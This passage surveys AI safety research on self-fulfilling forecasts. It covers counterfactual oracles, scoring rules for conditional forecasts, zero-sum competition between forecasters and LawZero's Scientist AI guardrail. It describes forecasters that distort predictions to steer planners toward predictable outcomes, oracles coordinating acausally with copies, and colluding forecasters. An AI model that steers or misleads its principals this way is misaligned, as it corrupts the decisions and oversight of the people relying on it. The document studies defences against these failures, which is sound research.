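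Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle that reasons like this *acausal*, because it considers how its own choice correlates with others' choices, even though it does not cause them. A *causal* oracle treats its copies' answers as fixed, so it has no reason to send the message. Hudson and Treutlein hope that training produces causal oracles by default, but they concede that a clever acausal oracle would behave just like a causal one on training cases where coordinating gains it nothing.

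The argument also matters when an oracle answers a series of questions. An oracle that optimizes its total score could distort a published answer so that people ask easier questions later. One that maximizes total accuracy does best when people ask many easy questions in quick succession, while one that minimizes total error does best when they stop asking. Having the oracle answer about a counterfactual world does not prevent this, because its answers still affect which questions people ask next in the real world. Gradient updates on single erased episodes should discourage this behaviour, since they penalize any loss of accuracy in the current episode. Hudson and Treutlein think training could plausibly produce an oracle that considers only the current question, but they know of no way to guarantee this or test for it.

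### Does training produce the intended counterfactual?

An oracle can answer about a counterfactual world and still be trying to influence the real one. Hudson and Treutlein compare it to someone asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may give whatever answer impresses their friends. Hudson and Treutlein therefore consider a counterfactual oracle safer than an ordinary one only to the extent that it is also consequence-blind.

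A counterfactual oracle might know that people will probably read its answer, but aim only to be accurate in the case where they don't. Random erasure is a fairly direct way to train this. Alternatively, the oracle might believe that nobody ever reads its answers. An oracle with that false belief would be safer, since it wouldn't know that it had any influence to use, but it is much harder to build. Developers would have to remove the relevant facts from the model or its training data, and a capable model might work them out again from something as basic as the fact that machines can make predictions.

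Training may favour an oracle that just reports its estimate over one that picks the report with the best expected score, because the first is simpler. Suppose an outcome has two self-consistent forecasts, 80% and 30%. An oracle that optimizes its expected Brier score would choose 80%, where the expected loss is 0.16 instead of 0.21. An oracle that just reports its estimate would not favour either. Both oracles have to estimate the probability, but the optimizer also has to work out which report will score best, and during training that extra step never improves its score. The idea that training will favour the simpler oracle is still a hope, and nobody has tested it on systems that can do the extra step well.

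### Telling a model that nobody will read its answer

Random erasure requires continued training. With a language model that has already learned to predict text, one can instead describe a situation in the prompt and ask what would follow, without further training. Hubinger and colleagues consider whether this method, which they call conditioning, could prevent self-fulfilling forecasts.

Even a model that cares only about accuracy could be dangerous. Such a model favours forecasts that make the world more predictable, which could include forecasts that lead to people's deaths, since living people are harder to predict than dead ones. People would presumably refuse to act on a forecast they recognised as disastrous, but they are poor judges of complicated futures. A forecast can also fulfil itself even when everyone dislikes the outcome. If a trusted model predicts a market crash, for example,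 each investor does better by selling, even though all of them would prefer that nobody sold.

Telling the model that people ignored its answer may backfire. People rarely ignore a powerful forecaster, so the model may infer an unusual cause, such as a deceptive AI having already taken control, and predict what would happen in that world. Hubinger and colleagues prefer a prompt in which people committed in advance to ignoring the answer if a random number generator produced a certain number, and the generator then produced that number. This gives the unlikely event a harmless explanation, provided the model treats the number as random. It might instead infer that someone had rigged the generator. The people in the predicted world might also notice their strange luck, conclude that they were living in a simulation, and change their behaviour.

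Other forecasters are also a problem, because the model may predict that another AI will forecast its answer and publish that forecast. Hubinger and colleagues are pessimistic about asking a model to assume that nobody reads its output. They are somewhat more hopeful about describing worlds without powerful AI, or asking only about the past, which no answer can affect. Even then, a model that takes its own existence into account may predict a past that includes the events leading to its creation. If it predicts that similar models exist there, it may also treat their answers as correlated with its own, which brings back the original problem.

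### Answers about a world without the warning

Even if all these problems were solved, the oracle's answer would still be about a world in which nobody reads it. Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that reading a counterfactual answer makes its premise false, so the answer "describes the wrong world" where beliefs affect the outcome.

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range. In his example, a start-up's chance of success depends on what its founder and investors read, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct if published. Choosing one of them would be a decision about the founder's future, and Heitzig doesn't want the oracle to make it. His rule starts with the chance of success if the oracle declined to answer, then adds the chances that would result from reporting each part of the range, until there is nothing new to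 add. If the chance without an answer is 0.4, the range extends down to 0.1 but never reaches 0.8 or 0.9. A wider version of the rule covers everything from 0.1 to 0.9.

For the company that earns 6 if nobody reads the forecast, a version of the rule that reports intervals would give the range from 6, the counterfactual answer, to 10.5, the self-confirming forecast. This assumes that publishing a range never has a more extreme effect than publishing a single number within it. The oracle must also know how people would react to reports it has never made. Heitzig leaves open how it could learn this, since outcomes are observed only for the report actually made.

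A warning, though, should describe what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that prevent themselves from coming true. No published forecast can be correct in the hospital, but a counterfactual oracle can still report that the risk of death is 90% if nobody warns the doctors. The doctors read this and give the extra care, which lowers the risk and makes the published forecast look wrong. The hospital therefore has to judge the oracle by its erased forecasts.

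Later proposals for non-agentic AI keep parts of the idea. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking the system how likely an event is, assuming that someone deletes the answer or takes a fixed precaution. A second copy of the system would then assess whether showing people the answer could cause harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) credits earlier designs that disconnect an oracle from its effects, but relies mainly on training that gives the predictor no stake in outcomes.

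### What a planner can use

A planner uses forecasts to choose actions, so when a forecast is erased, the planner has to choose without it. Suppose the company with the old database can migrate everything in one night or move one table at a time over a week. It asks a counterfactual oracle whether the migration will succeed. If the planner uses the one-night plan whenever it gets no answer, a forecast of 0.6 is the oracle's estimate of the chance that the one-night plan would succeed. That forecast may persuade the planner to move the tables one at a time, but it contains no information about whether doing so would go better.

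The planner can avoid this difficulty by asking about things that its choice does not affect, such as how many customers will use the site that weekend. It can also ask whether the default plan will fail, and look for alternatives whenever failure seems likely.

To find out whether the week-long plan would succeed, the company has to carry it out in some of the erased episodes. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly point out that an oracle's answer about whether a medical treatment works is informative only if doctors test the treatment when an erasure occurs. Scoring forecasts about many plans this way takes a lot of questions. If there are a hundred possible plans, each tried equally often, and the erasure rate is 1%, each plan averages one scored case per 10,000 questions. Many of those plans would also be bad, and the company would have to carry them out to score the forecasts about them.

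## When a planner chooses by the forecast

A company choosing between a one-night migration and a week-long one needs two forecasts, each giving the chance that one of the plans will succeed if the company adopts it. A *conditional forecast* is a set of forecasts like these, one for each action the planner might take. Climate scientists publish conditional forecasts when they project global temperatures under several air pollution scenarios. Conditional forecasts don't have to be hidden from their readers, as a counterfactual oracle's do, because they already allow for whatever the readers decide.

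### What conditioning on the action removes

Most forecasts that change an outcome do so by changing what somebody does. A conditional forecast gives the outcome's probability for each thing that person might do, so their choice can't make it wrong. Boeken and colleagues call the property behind this *forecast invariance*. Write F for the forecast, A for the action and Y for the outcome. Then Y given A is forecast-invariant if

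P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where do(F) means that the forecaster publishes F, whether or not it is true. In other words, once the action is settled, the outcome has the same probabilities whatever the forecast was.

Their Theorem 1 says when a causal diagram guarantees this. Take a diagram in which the forecast may affect the action and the outcome, and consider every model that fits it. Boeken and colleagues prove that four statements are equivalent:

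- Every such model has a forecast that is correct for each action with some chance of happening.
- Every such model has a forecast that is correct for all actions, including those that never happen.
- Y given A is forecast-invariant in every such model.
- The action *d-separates* the forecast from the outcome, meaning that the diagram leaves no open route between them once the action is known.

Designers can check the last condition in the diagram. It holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. If either requirement fails, a correct forecast may still exist in a particular case, but the diagram doesn't guarantee one.

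No single forecast can be correct in their Covid example, because officials impose social distancing, which prevents the outbreak, only when the forecast is high. A conditional forecast can put the probability of many cases at 100% without distancing and 0% with it. The officials choose distancing because its forecast is lower, and that forecast proves correct when the outbreak doesn't happen. Similarly, in Hudson's intensive care example, the pair of forecasts "90% without extra care, 20% with it" is correct whatever the doctors do.

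### The incentive to steer the choice

The patient either gets the extra care or doesn't, so only one of the two forecasts can be checked against an outcome. Suppose the forecaster's score is the Brier loss on that forecast. If it reports honestly, the doctors give the care, and its expected loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it instead reports a 90% risk of death without the care and 95% with it, the care looks harmful, so the doctors withhold it, and the expected loss falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The patient's risk of death is then 90% when it could have been 20%. Hudson points out that this is the forecaster's best strategy. The false forecast doesn't add to its loss, because nobody finds out what would have happened with the care.

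Conditioning on the action stops a forecast from falsifying itself, but the forecast still influences which action the planner chooses, and therefore the outcome and the forecaster's accuracy score. A forecaster that maximizes its score will steer the planner toward the action with the most predictable result. This is harmless when that action is also the best one, but the planner cannot tell when that is the case.

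The standard example comes from Othman and Sandholm's *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). One action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. The planner wants success and takes the action with the higher forecast. The forecaster receives the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If it is honest, the planner takes the first action, and the expected score is

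0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693.

If it gives the first action only a 0.2 chance and stays honest about the second, the planner takes the second, and the expected score is

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562.

A higher score is better, so the forecaster gains by understating how good the better action is. Switching to the Brier score doesn't help, because the expected loss is 0.25 for an honest forecast and about 0.19 for the dishonest one.

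### What the impossibility results say

Under the *max decision rule*, a planner always takes the action whose forecast it likes best. Othman and Sandholm proved that, with a single forecaster, no symmetric scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper when the planner uses the max decision rule. A scoring rule is *symmetric* if relabelling the outcomes makes no difference, so correctly predicting a failure earns the same score as correctly predicting a success. It is *quasi-strictly proper* if honesty is always a best strategy and any false forecast for the action taken does strictly worse. The incentive for honesty about the other actions can only be weak, because the planner never sees their outcomes.

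Symmetry is the reason to want a pure forecaster. With a symmetric score, developers don't have to write down how good or bad each outcome is, a task that Hudson counts among the famously hard parts of aligning AI.

Boeken and colleagues prove a broader result about planners who may respond to forecasts in any way, not just by taking the best-looking action. Even with forecast invariance, no ordinary scoring rule guarantees an honest forecast for the action that the planner takes. Suppose a cautious manager adopts the week-long migration only if its forecast chance of success is at least 95%, and otherwise runs the one-night plan. The true chances of success are 90% and 50%. Honest forecasts lead to the one-night plan and an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If the forecaster claims 95% for the week-long plan, the manager adopts it, and the expected loss is 0.0925, of which only 0.0025 comes from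 the exaggeration. Exaggerating therefore lowers the forecaster's expected loss, even though the outcome tests the exaggerated forecast.

### Choosing at random

One solution is to give up the max rule, under which the planner always chooses the option with the best forecast. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash et al., 2011) studies markets in which experts take turns revising a forecast and earn money for each improvement. Suppose a project manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B 80%, but an expert believes A's chance is 70% and agrees with B's figure. Correcting A's figure alone earns the expert nothing, because the manager will still hire B. If the expert first lowers B's figure below 70% and then corrects A's, the manager hires A and the expert is paid for the correction.

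In the remedy from Chen and colleagues, the planner takes each action with some nonzero probability d and divides the forecaster's score by d. If the planner takes an action that had a probability of one in a hundred, the score is multiplied by 100. In the expected score, d cancels, leaving the sum of the expected scores for all the actions. The forecaster therefore can't gain by influencing the planner's choice, and its forecast for every action affects its expected score. Chen and colleagues prove that honest forecasts for all actions can be strictly optimal only if every action has a positive probability. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, derive the division by d from a more general theorem that covers every proper score for this kind of planner.

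The drawback is that the planner must sometimes do what it believes is wrong. In the intensive care unit, withholding the extra care from 1% of patients would lead to as many deaths as hiding 1% of a counterfactual oracle's answers. Making bad choices rarer makes the scores vary more, because each score is divided by the probability of the action taken. If the planner takes the second action in Othman and Sandholm's example 1% of the time, an honest forecaster scores about −139 whenever that action succeeds. With a fixed budget for paying experts, each action needs a minimum probability, equal to its largest possible payment before this division, as a fraction of the budget. If that payment is $100 and the budget is $10,000, the minimum is 1%, and a planner with a hundred actions has to choose among them uniformly at random.

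Chen and colleagues concede that a promise to hire the slower developer now and then isn't credible. The promise is easier to keep in machine learning, because a program can draw random numbers. In simulations for *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) used scores of this type to train groups of agents whose combined reports guide a choice. But Hudson notes that very rare actions then require very large amounts of training data.

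### Paying the forecaster for results

Another option is to give up symmetry and pay the forecaster more when things go well. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer analyse an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its result. The planner always follows the recommendation. They define a *decision scoring rule* as a formula that pays the expert based on the forecast and the outcome. The rule is proper if the expert does best by recommending the best action and forecasting honestly.

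They show that every proper rule amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the planner's project. In a simple version, the expert reports an expected value m, the project turns out to be worth y, and the payment is

my − m²/2.

The expert in effect buys m shares, each paying y, at a price that rises with the number bought. If the true expected value is μ, the expected payment is mμ − m²/2. This is highest at m = μ, where it equals μ²/2. So the expert reports μ honestly and, as long as the values are positive, recommends the action with the largest μ.

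When a project can only succeed (y = 1) or fail (y = 0), doubling this payment gives y − (y − m)², which is one point for success minus the Brier loss. Damani and colleagues used this reward to train language models to state their confidence. Their proof that such a model never gains by failing on purpose uses the same algebra as the proof here that a forecaster never gains by recommending a worse action.

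The method rewards honesty about less of the forecast when there are more than two possible outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a proper rule can strictly reward honesty about the best action and its expected value, but not about anything else in the forecast of that action's outcome. A migration, for example, might finish on time, finish late or lose data. If the payment also depended on getting each of those probabilities right, the expert would sometimes recommend a worse plan with a more certain result. Boeken and colleagues find that the planner can partly avoid this problem if it knows that any two actions differ in expected value by more than some amount Δ. It can then add an ordinary accuracy score worth at most Δ, which is too small to change the recommendation.

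Someone still has to write the value of every outcome into the score. Hudson objects that this is often difficult, and that the method can fail if the outcome changes the planner's preferences or its ability to report them. The forecaster also gains a stake in the outcome because it shares a score with the actor. If it finds a way to influence the project other than by forecasting, it has an incentive to use it.

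A planner has to pay human experts their shares in money. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* (2020), Oesterheld and Conitzer consider experts who must work to learn anything useful, where the planner never sees how much effort this takes. When there is only one expert, the contract with the best worst-case guarantee gives that expert half of the profit. A developer training an AI forecaster rewards it with points instead of money, so the expense of the shares is a much weaker objection in that case.

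### Subtracting the uncertainty

The expected Brier loss is the sum of two terms, (q − p)² for misreporting and p(1 − p) for uncertainty. Only the second makes some actions more attractive to forecast than others. Boeken and colleagues propose estimating that term from the observed outcomes and subtracting it, leaving only the penalty for misreporting, which they call the *divergence*.

This requires several outcomes under the same forecast. If n cases received the same action and a fraction r of them succeeded, the estimated penalty for a forecast q is

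(r − q)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

Suppose two hospital wings adopt the same procedure, which works half the time, and the forecast was 0.5. The formula gives 0.25 when the two results agree and −0.25 when they differ. Each happens half the time, so the average is zero, as it should be for an honest forecast. An honest forecast of 0.25 for a procedure that works a quarter of the time also averages zero, so the forecaster no longer has an incentive to favor the more predictable procedure. The estimate is noisy with only two cases, but the noise doesn't affect the incentive as long as the average is right.

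The formula can't be used for a one-off decision, because with only one case it would divide by zero. It also gives the forecaster no incentive either to steer the planner towards a bad action or to avoid doing so. In Othman and Sandholm's example, a forecaster that understates how good the better action is leads the planner to choose the second action, and its expected penalty is zero, the same as for an honest forecast. To penalize such lies, the planner would have to take every action sometimes, which brings back the disadvantage of random choice.

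### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson keeps the symmetric score and lets the planner take the best action every time, but uses at least two forecasters. Each of the n forecasters reports a full set of conditional forecasts. After the planner takes action a, forecaster i receives

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ,ₐ) − [1/(n − 1)] Σⱼ≠ᵢ s(pⱼ,ₐ),

where pᵢ,ₐ is its forecast for action a and s is any symmetric, strictly proper score, computed from the outcome. Each forecaster thus receives its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals, and the scores of the whole group always sum to zero. (The general formula allows an extra term that depends only on the rivals' forecasts, which Hudson sets to zero in the theorems.) A more predictable action makes everybody more accurate, and the subtraction cancels that gain.

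The planner also needs a rule for combining the forecasts. In the main theorem, it compares the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action with the best one. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. It involves finding an *equilibrium*, a set of reports from which no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. The proof is easiest to follow with two forecasters.

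1. Either forecaster can copy the other and be sure of a score of 0. In equilibrium, then, neither expects less than 0, and because the scores sum to zero, neither expects more.
2. Suppose some forecast makes an action look better than the best action really is. The planner takes an action with such an inflated forecast. The rival could then tell the truth about that action without changing the choice, since only the more favourable forecast counts, and would expect a positive score. That contradicts step 1, so an equilibrium contains no such forecast.
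3. Suppose one forecaster understates the best action. The rival could tell the truth about it, the planner would take it, and the rival would again expect a positive score. So in equilibrium both are honest about the best action, and the planner takes it.

In the intensive care unit, if one forecaster falsely predicts a 95% risk with the extra care and its rival predicts 20%, the doctors act on the 20%. The false forecast scores worse than the rival's by (0.95 − 0.2)² ≈ 0.56.

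The table applies each method to Othman and Sandholm's example when the forecaster lies by giving a forecast of 0.2 for the action that succeeds half the time.

| Scoring method | Expected score if honest | Expected score for the lie | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score alone | −0.693 | −0.562 | The planner takes the worse action |
| Log score divided by the action's probability | −1.255 | −1.479 | The planner must sometimes take every action |
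| Shares in the project (success worth 1) | 0.125 | 0.031 | Someone must put a value on every outcome |
| Estimated divergence | 0 | 0 | Outcomes must repeat, and this lie goes unpunished |
| Zero-sum log score against an honest rival | 0 | −0.223 | The forecasters must share information and not coordinate |

Hudson also proves a converse, that a symmetric scoring rule can be quasi-strictly proper only if it has this zero-sum form. Developers are therefore unlikely to get honest conditional forecasts from a score they chose for other reasons.

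The guarantee is weaker for actions the planner doesn't take. A forecaster can moderately misstate the outcomes of these actions without penalty, but a large misstatement is risky, because a rival could forecast an outcome just good enough to get the planner to take the action, and then win on accuracy. Honesty would be strictly the best strategy for every action if the planner always took an action on which the forecasters disagreed. But even slight noise makes the forecasts differ on every action, so the planner's choice becomes arbitrary. Hudson more practically suggests randomizing only among actions the planner would be willing to try if it knew the truth. Competition then rewards honesty about all of those actions, and the planner never has to take a catastrophic action to keep its forecasters honest, unlike under Chen and colleagues' method.

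### The experiment with eight actions

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A fixed, randomly initialized network determined the true probability of each outcome. A simulated planner with random preferences chose actions randomly, with a higher probability of choosing those with higher expected value according to the forecasts.

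Gradients don't normally pass through a planner's decision, but Hudson let them, so each update could improve the score by changing the planner's choice as well as by improving the forecasts. One group of networks trained this way with no protection. A second group competed against a *detached* copy of the same network, one behind a stop-gradient. A third used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from one model, and updated each against a detached version of the other.

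Competing with an identical copy sounds pointless, since the score is always exactly zero, but the gradient isn't. Write Dₐ for the probability that the planner takes action a, and p′ for the copy's forecasts. The network maximizes

Σₐ Dₐ [s(pₐ) − s(p′ₐ)].

A small change in the forecasts can affect this sum by shifting the probabilities Dₐ or by changing s(pₐ). The first effect is multiplied by the term in brackets, which is zero because the copy makes identical forecasts. This leaves only the second effect, which rewards only accuracy.

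The unprotected networks became the most accurate about the action the planner took, because they steered it towards predictable ones. Their average accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the planner's results stopped improving. Hudson explains that the problem reinforces itself because the worse a network's forecast for an action becomes, the more the network gains by steering the planner away from that action. Under both zero-sum methods, accuracy on all the actions and the planner's results kept improving.

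In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer. Training against an identical copy removed the steering about as well as blocking the gradient through the planner's choice, as the formula predicts. The dropout version removed it faster and more completely. Hudson guesses that this is because, when two forecasts differ slightly, the more accurate one gains if the planner takes the action in question, which may lead the planner to consider neglected actions again. The main results held under several changes to the set-up, including a Brier-based score, a planner that averages the forecasts, and earlier training on historical data.

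This is good evidence that the gradients match the theory. It is much weaker evidence about a capable forecaster that works out on its own how its readers will respond, because the incentive to steer in these experiments came from a gradient that Hudson had added and could neutralize. In a discussion of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson also acknowledges that the method is hard to combine with pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from existing records, because the model's forecasts cannot affect those records.

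### Forecasters that know different things

The zero-sum proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Suppose instead that both forecasters know the week-long migration succeeds 80% of the time, but only one has seen a trial run of the one-night plan. The trial puts that plan's chance of success at 70%, while the other forecaster's best guess is 50%. If both are honest, the company picks the week-long plan and they tie, so the better-informed forecaster gains nothing from having seen the trial. If the better-informed forecaster instead claims 81% for the one-night plan, the company switches to that plan, even though it is worse. The exaggeration adds about 0.01 to that forecaster's expected Brier loss, but its rival's ignorance adds 0.04 to the rival's, so the forecaster that exaggerated finishes about 0.03 ahead.

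Averaging the two forecasts doesn't fix this. The informed forecaster can then be honest about the one-night plan and claim that the week-long plan has only a 30% chance. The averages become 60% and 55%, the company again picks the one-night plan, and the informed forecaster gains the full 0.04. As with the project manager, an expert has an incentive to steer the decision toward the option where its information gives it an advantage.

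Oesterheld and Conitzer show that redesigning the scores cannot remove the difficulty in general. Suppose an expert might know anything at all about the actions, whatever the other experts report. Then any mechanism that always finds the best action must pay that expert through a proper decision scoring rule, which amounts to giving the expert shares in the project. The mechanism cannot let any expert profit from the project's failure, and it cannot pay for accuracy as such. Zero-sum competition avoids this result only under the assumption that the forecasters have no private information.

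Hudson considers the assumption less worrying when both forecasters are the same model, and the dropout runs, in which the two forecasts differed, produced no dishonesty. But dropout creates small random differences, not a case where one forecaster knows something important that the other could not have known. A developer can help prevent that case by giving both forecasters the same data and tools. The forecasts will still contain honest errors, and a planner that looks for the most favourable forecast will tend to find them.

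### Forecasters that cooperate or take sides

Because the scores sum to zero, a group of forecasters can't raise or lower its total by colluding. If both forecasters in Othman and Sandholm's example claim 0.2 for the better action, the planner takes the worse one and each forecaster scores 0, as they would if both had been honest. Such an agreement is unstable only because either forecaster could expect to score 0.223 by breaking it and telling the truth.

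Competition might not keep forecasters honest if they are copies of one model. An acausal oracle, which treats its copies' answers as tied to its own, would expect its rival to give the same answer. It would then expect to score 0 whatever it answered, so the competition would give it no reason to be honest. Putting both forecasters into one model helps with private information but makes this problem more likely.

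Coordination can help the planner when some forecasters cooperate against a liar, but not when all of them cooperate. If the planner averages the forecasts of three or more forecasters, one honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the others' false reports about the best action. The preprint version of Hudson's paper proves that averaging still works if groups of forecasters can change their reports together, because everyone except a liar can then jointly gain from the lie.

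These scoring methods also assume that a forecaster doesn't care which action the planner takes, except through its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) drops that assumption. In its example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision, so that the payment and the gain together reward honesty. The mayor has to know how much the forecaster gains. If she knows only roughly, Boutilier can still bound how far the forecast will stray from an honest one and how much worse her decision will be.

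The mayor's case is easier than a planner's because where he holds the ceremony doesn't affect whether it rains, so he can always check the forecast. With zero-sum scores, lying can be stable if the forecasters share an interest in which action is chosen. In the two-action example, if both value the worse action at more than about 0.14 points, they can both forecast just below 0.25 for the better action, and neither gains by telling the truth. Developers can't subtract such an interest from the score if they don't know the model has it.

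### Actions that leave too much open

Forecast invariance holds only if the action covers everything the forecast might influence. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but hasn't decided what to order. If the forecaster predicts that the diner won't enjoy a restaurant, the diner may order something cheap there and find the meal as disappointing as predicted. "The one-night migration" has the same gap. Even if the company sticks to the plan, a pessimistic forecast may lead the engineers to assign fewer people or skip a rehearsal, and so help cause the failure. In the diagram, this is an arrow from forecast to outcome that bypasses the action.

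The remedy is to describe actions in more detail, but this quickly increases their number. Ten yes-or-no details make 1,024 versions of one plan. Hudson shows that the planner can avoid comparing them all by splitting the actions into two halves, asking the competing forecasters how things will go if its final choice comes from one half or the other, keeping the better half and repeating. With 1,024 versions this takes ten comparisons. Hudson proves that the forecasters still have an incentive to be honest, even though earlier answers affect later questions.

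As a shortcut, the planner can ask one forecaster which action the planner will choose, then have the competing forecasters compare that action with all the others taken together. The first forecast isn't zero-sum and could be self-fulfilling on its own, but the comparison checks it, because the planner keeps the named action only if nothing else looks better. With or without the shortcut, the search covers only the details included in the description, and a forecast can still influence whatever the description leaves out.

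## Scientist AI: a predictor trained without feedback from its consequences

Counterfactual oracles and zero-sum scores both train a forecaster on outcomes that become known after it answers, then try to remove its incentive to influence them. LawZero's design, Scientist AI, instead trains its forecaster, the *Predictor*, on a dataset that is complete before training starts. The consequences of the Predictor's answers must not change its weights or affect which version LawZero keeps. Bengio and colleagues describe the design and give a mathematical argument that this kind of training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor.

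Scientist AI is meant to avoid *implicit agency*, meaning goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified. Language models first learn to imitate people, who have goals, and developers then reward the models for answers that human raters like. Either step may teach a model to choose its answers for their effects. Scientist AI changes the data so that the model doesn't learn to imitate people, and restricts the training signal so that it isn't rewarded for pleasing raters.

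### The parts of the design

Before training, a process called *contextualization* rewrites the source material so that every record is true. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proved theorems become plain facts. Everything else becomes a *communication act*, a record that a certain source said something at a certain time. For example, the dataset would record that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, but would not state the claim as fact. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen if flat-Earth pages flooded the internet. An ordinary language model trained on them would tend to generate text claiming that the Earth is flat, while a model trained on contextualized data would just learn more about the people who write such pages.

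The Predictor takes a statement y and context x, and returns Q(y | x), its probability that y is true given x. Its training target is the *Bayesian posterior*. Computing this exactly would mean starting with a very broad range of hypotheses about how the world works, giving simpler ones more weight, and then reweighting them all by how well they explain the dataset. That isn't feasible, so the Predictor approximates it. It keeps no memory between questions. It also does not start from an existing language model, because the safety argument depends on it having learned only from contextualized data.

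A second trained model, the *Explainer*, generates statements that might help answer a question, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. Suppose the question is whether the software migration will succeed, and the Explainer generates the statement that the old database may contain corrupted records. The Predictor assigns that a probability of 0.25, and assigns success a probability of 0.3 with corrupted records and 0.7 without them. Its answer is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.6.

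Fornasiere and colleagues call the Explainer the *generator* and the Predictor the *estimator*, and argue that only the estimator has to be neutral. They compare the pair to an untrusted prover, who may offer any argument, and a trustworthy verifier, who checks it. The calculation supports this if the Predictor's probabilities are consistent with one another, because the result is then 0.6 whichever statement the Explainer suggests. But a real Predictor will not be perfectly consistent, so a misleading Explainer could still skew the result by suggesting statements whose probabilities the Predictor gets wrong.

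During training, the Explainer must also include "X is true" among the possible explanations whenever a record shows that somebody claimed X. The Predictor then has to estimate whether people's claims are true, even on subjects where the dataset contains few plain facts. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) was asked which part of the programme might be hardest and named the risk that such unobserved statements drift from their ordinary meaning. "X is true" might come to mean something more like "people would say X".

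### From a question to a refusal

The scaffold is a layer between the Predictor and its users. LawZero illustrates the scaffold's role with the example of a user who asks whether doing X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin.

1. The scaffold passes the statement to the Predictor, which gives it a probability of 55%.
2. The scaffold then asks how likely a designated harm is if the user receives this answer. In the example, the estimate is 30%.
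3. It asks how likely the same harm is if the user receives no answer.
4. If the answer adds too much risk, the scaffold returns the symbol *noprediction*. Otherwise the user sees 55%.

The Predictor used in this way is called the *guardrail*. Designers choose the harmful event H and a threshold α, and the scaffold withholds an answer q when

logit Q(H | q released) − logit Q(H | nothing released) ≥ α,

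where logit p is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). LawZero gives no figure for step 3. If the risk without an answer were 1%, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42 and raise the log-odds by 3.75.

Measuring risk in log-odds makes the guardrail sensitive to rare disasters. An answer that raises a risk from one in a million to one in ten thousand adds 4.6 to the log-odds, more than in the toxin example. But an answer that raises a risk from 40% to 60% adds only 0.8, so a scaffold with a threshold of 1 would release that answer.

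The same test can screen the actions of another AI system. Suppose the migration agent is about to delete the old database. The scaffold has the predictor estimate how likely customers are to lose data if the agent deletes it now and if the agent waits, then blocks the deletion if the difference is too large. Waiting is clearly safe here, but blocking a command halfway through copying a table might itself lose data. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is always the cautious choice, and say that cases where it isn't need a separate analysis.

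### What consequence invariance forbids

*Consequence invariance* is the property of a training process that never rewards or selects a predictor for what its deployed answers bring about. The loss, the rule for updating weights and the rule for choosing among saved versions must all ignore those effects. Developers therefore may not

- reward or penalize the Predictor for anything that happens after the scaffold releases an answer, including the answer turning out right or wrong;
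- choose between saved versions by how accurate each one proved in use; or
- add the outcomes of released answers to the dataset of the current training run.

Bengio also rules out training that rewards the Predictor for the anticipated effects of its answers. For example, a Predictor that models the world could predict that certain biased answers would persuade engineers to give it more computing power, which would reduce its future errors.

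The Predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Training can penalize it for a forecast that disagrees with what the past data imply, but not for causing a bad outcome. One way to enforce this is to split the loss into a part that trains the Predictor's beliefs about the past and how the world works, and a part that trains its forecasts of the future. A stop-gradient between the two parts keeps forecast errors from changing the beliefs.

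In the influence diagram, no arrow runs from a counterfactual oracle's hidden answers to the outcome. Consequence invariance instead removes the arrow from the outcome to the score, so people can read every answer the scaffold releases.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. The definition involves relabelling future events in a way that doesn't change the Predictor's starting assumptions, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if applying such a relabelling to both a Predictor and its next version doesn't change the probability that training updates the first to the second.

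In the paper's example, a point moves one step left or right at a time, and a forecast of "right" makes a move to the right more likely. A Predictor could drive the point to position 10 by forecasting "right" whenever the point is below 10 and "left" whenever it is above. A second, mirror-image Predictor would drive the point to −10. A training process that rewarded reaching 10 would favour the first Predictor over the second, which the definition forbids.

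Bengio and colleagues prove that such relabelling does not affect the Bayesian posterior, so in this example the posterior cannot steer towards 10. They require less of the training process. If the starting weights are symmetric too, training is equally likely to produce either of the two steering Predictors, but that alone does not make either unlikely. The symmetry also does not exclude a Predictor that holds the point at 0, because its mirror image does the same. The rest of the safety argument has to show that Predictors which steer towards harm are rare.

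### Answers that change what they predict

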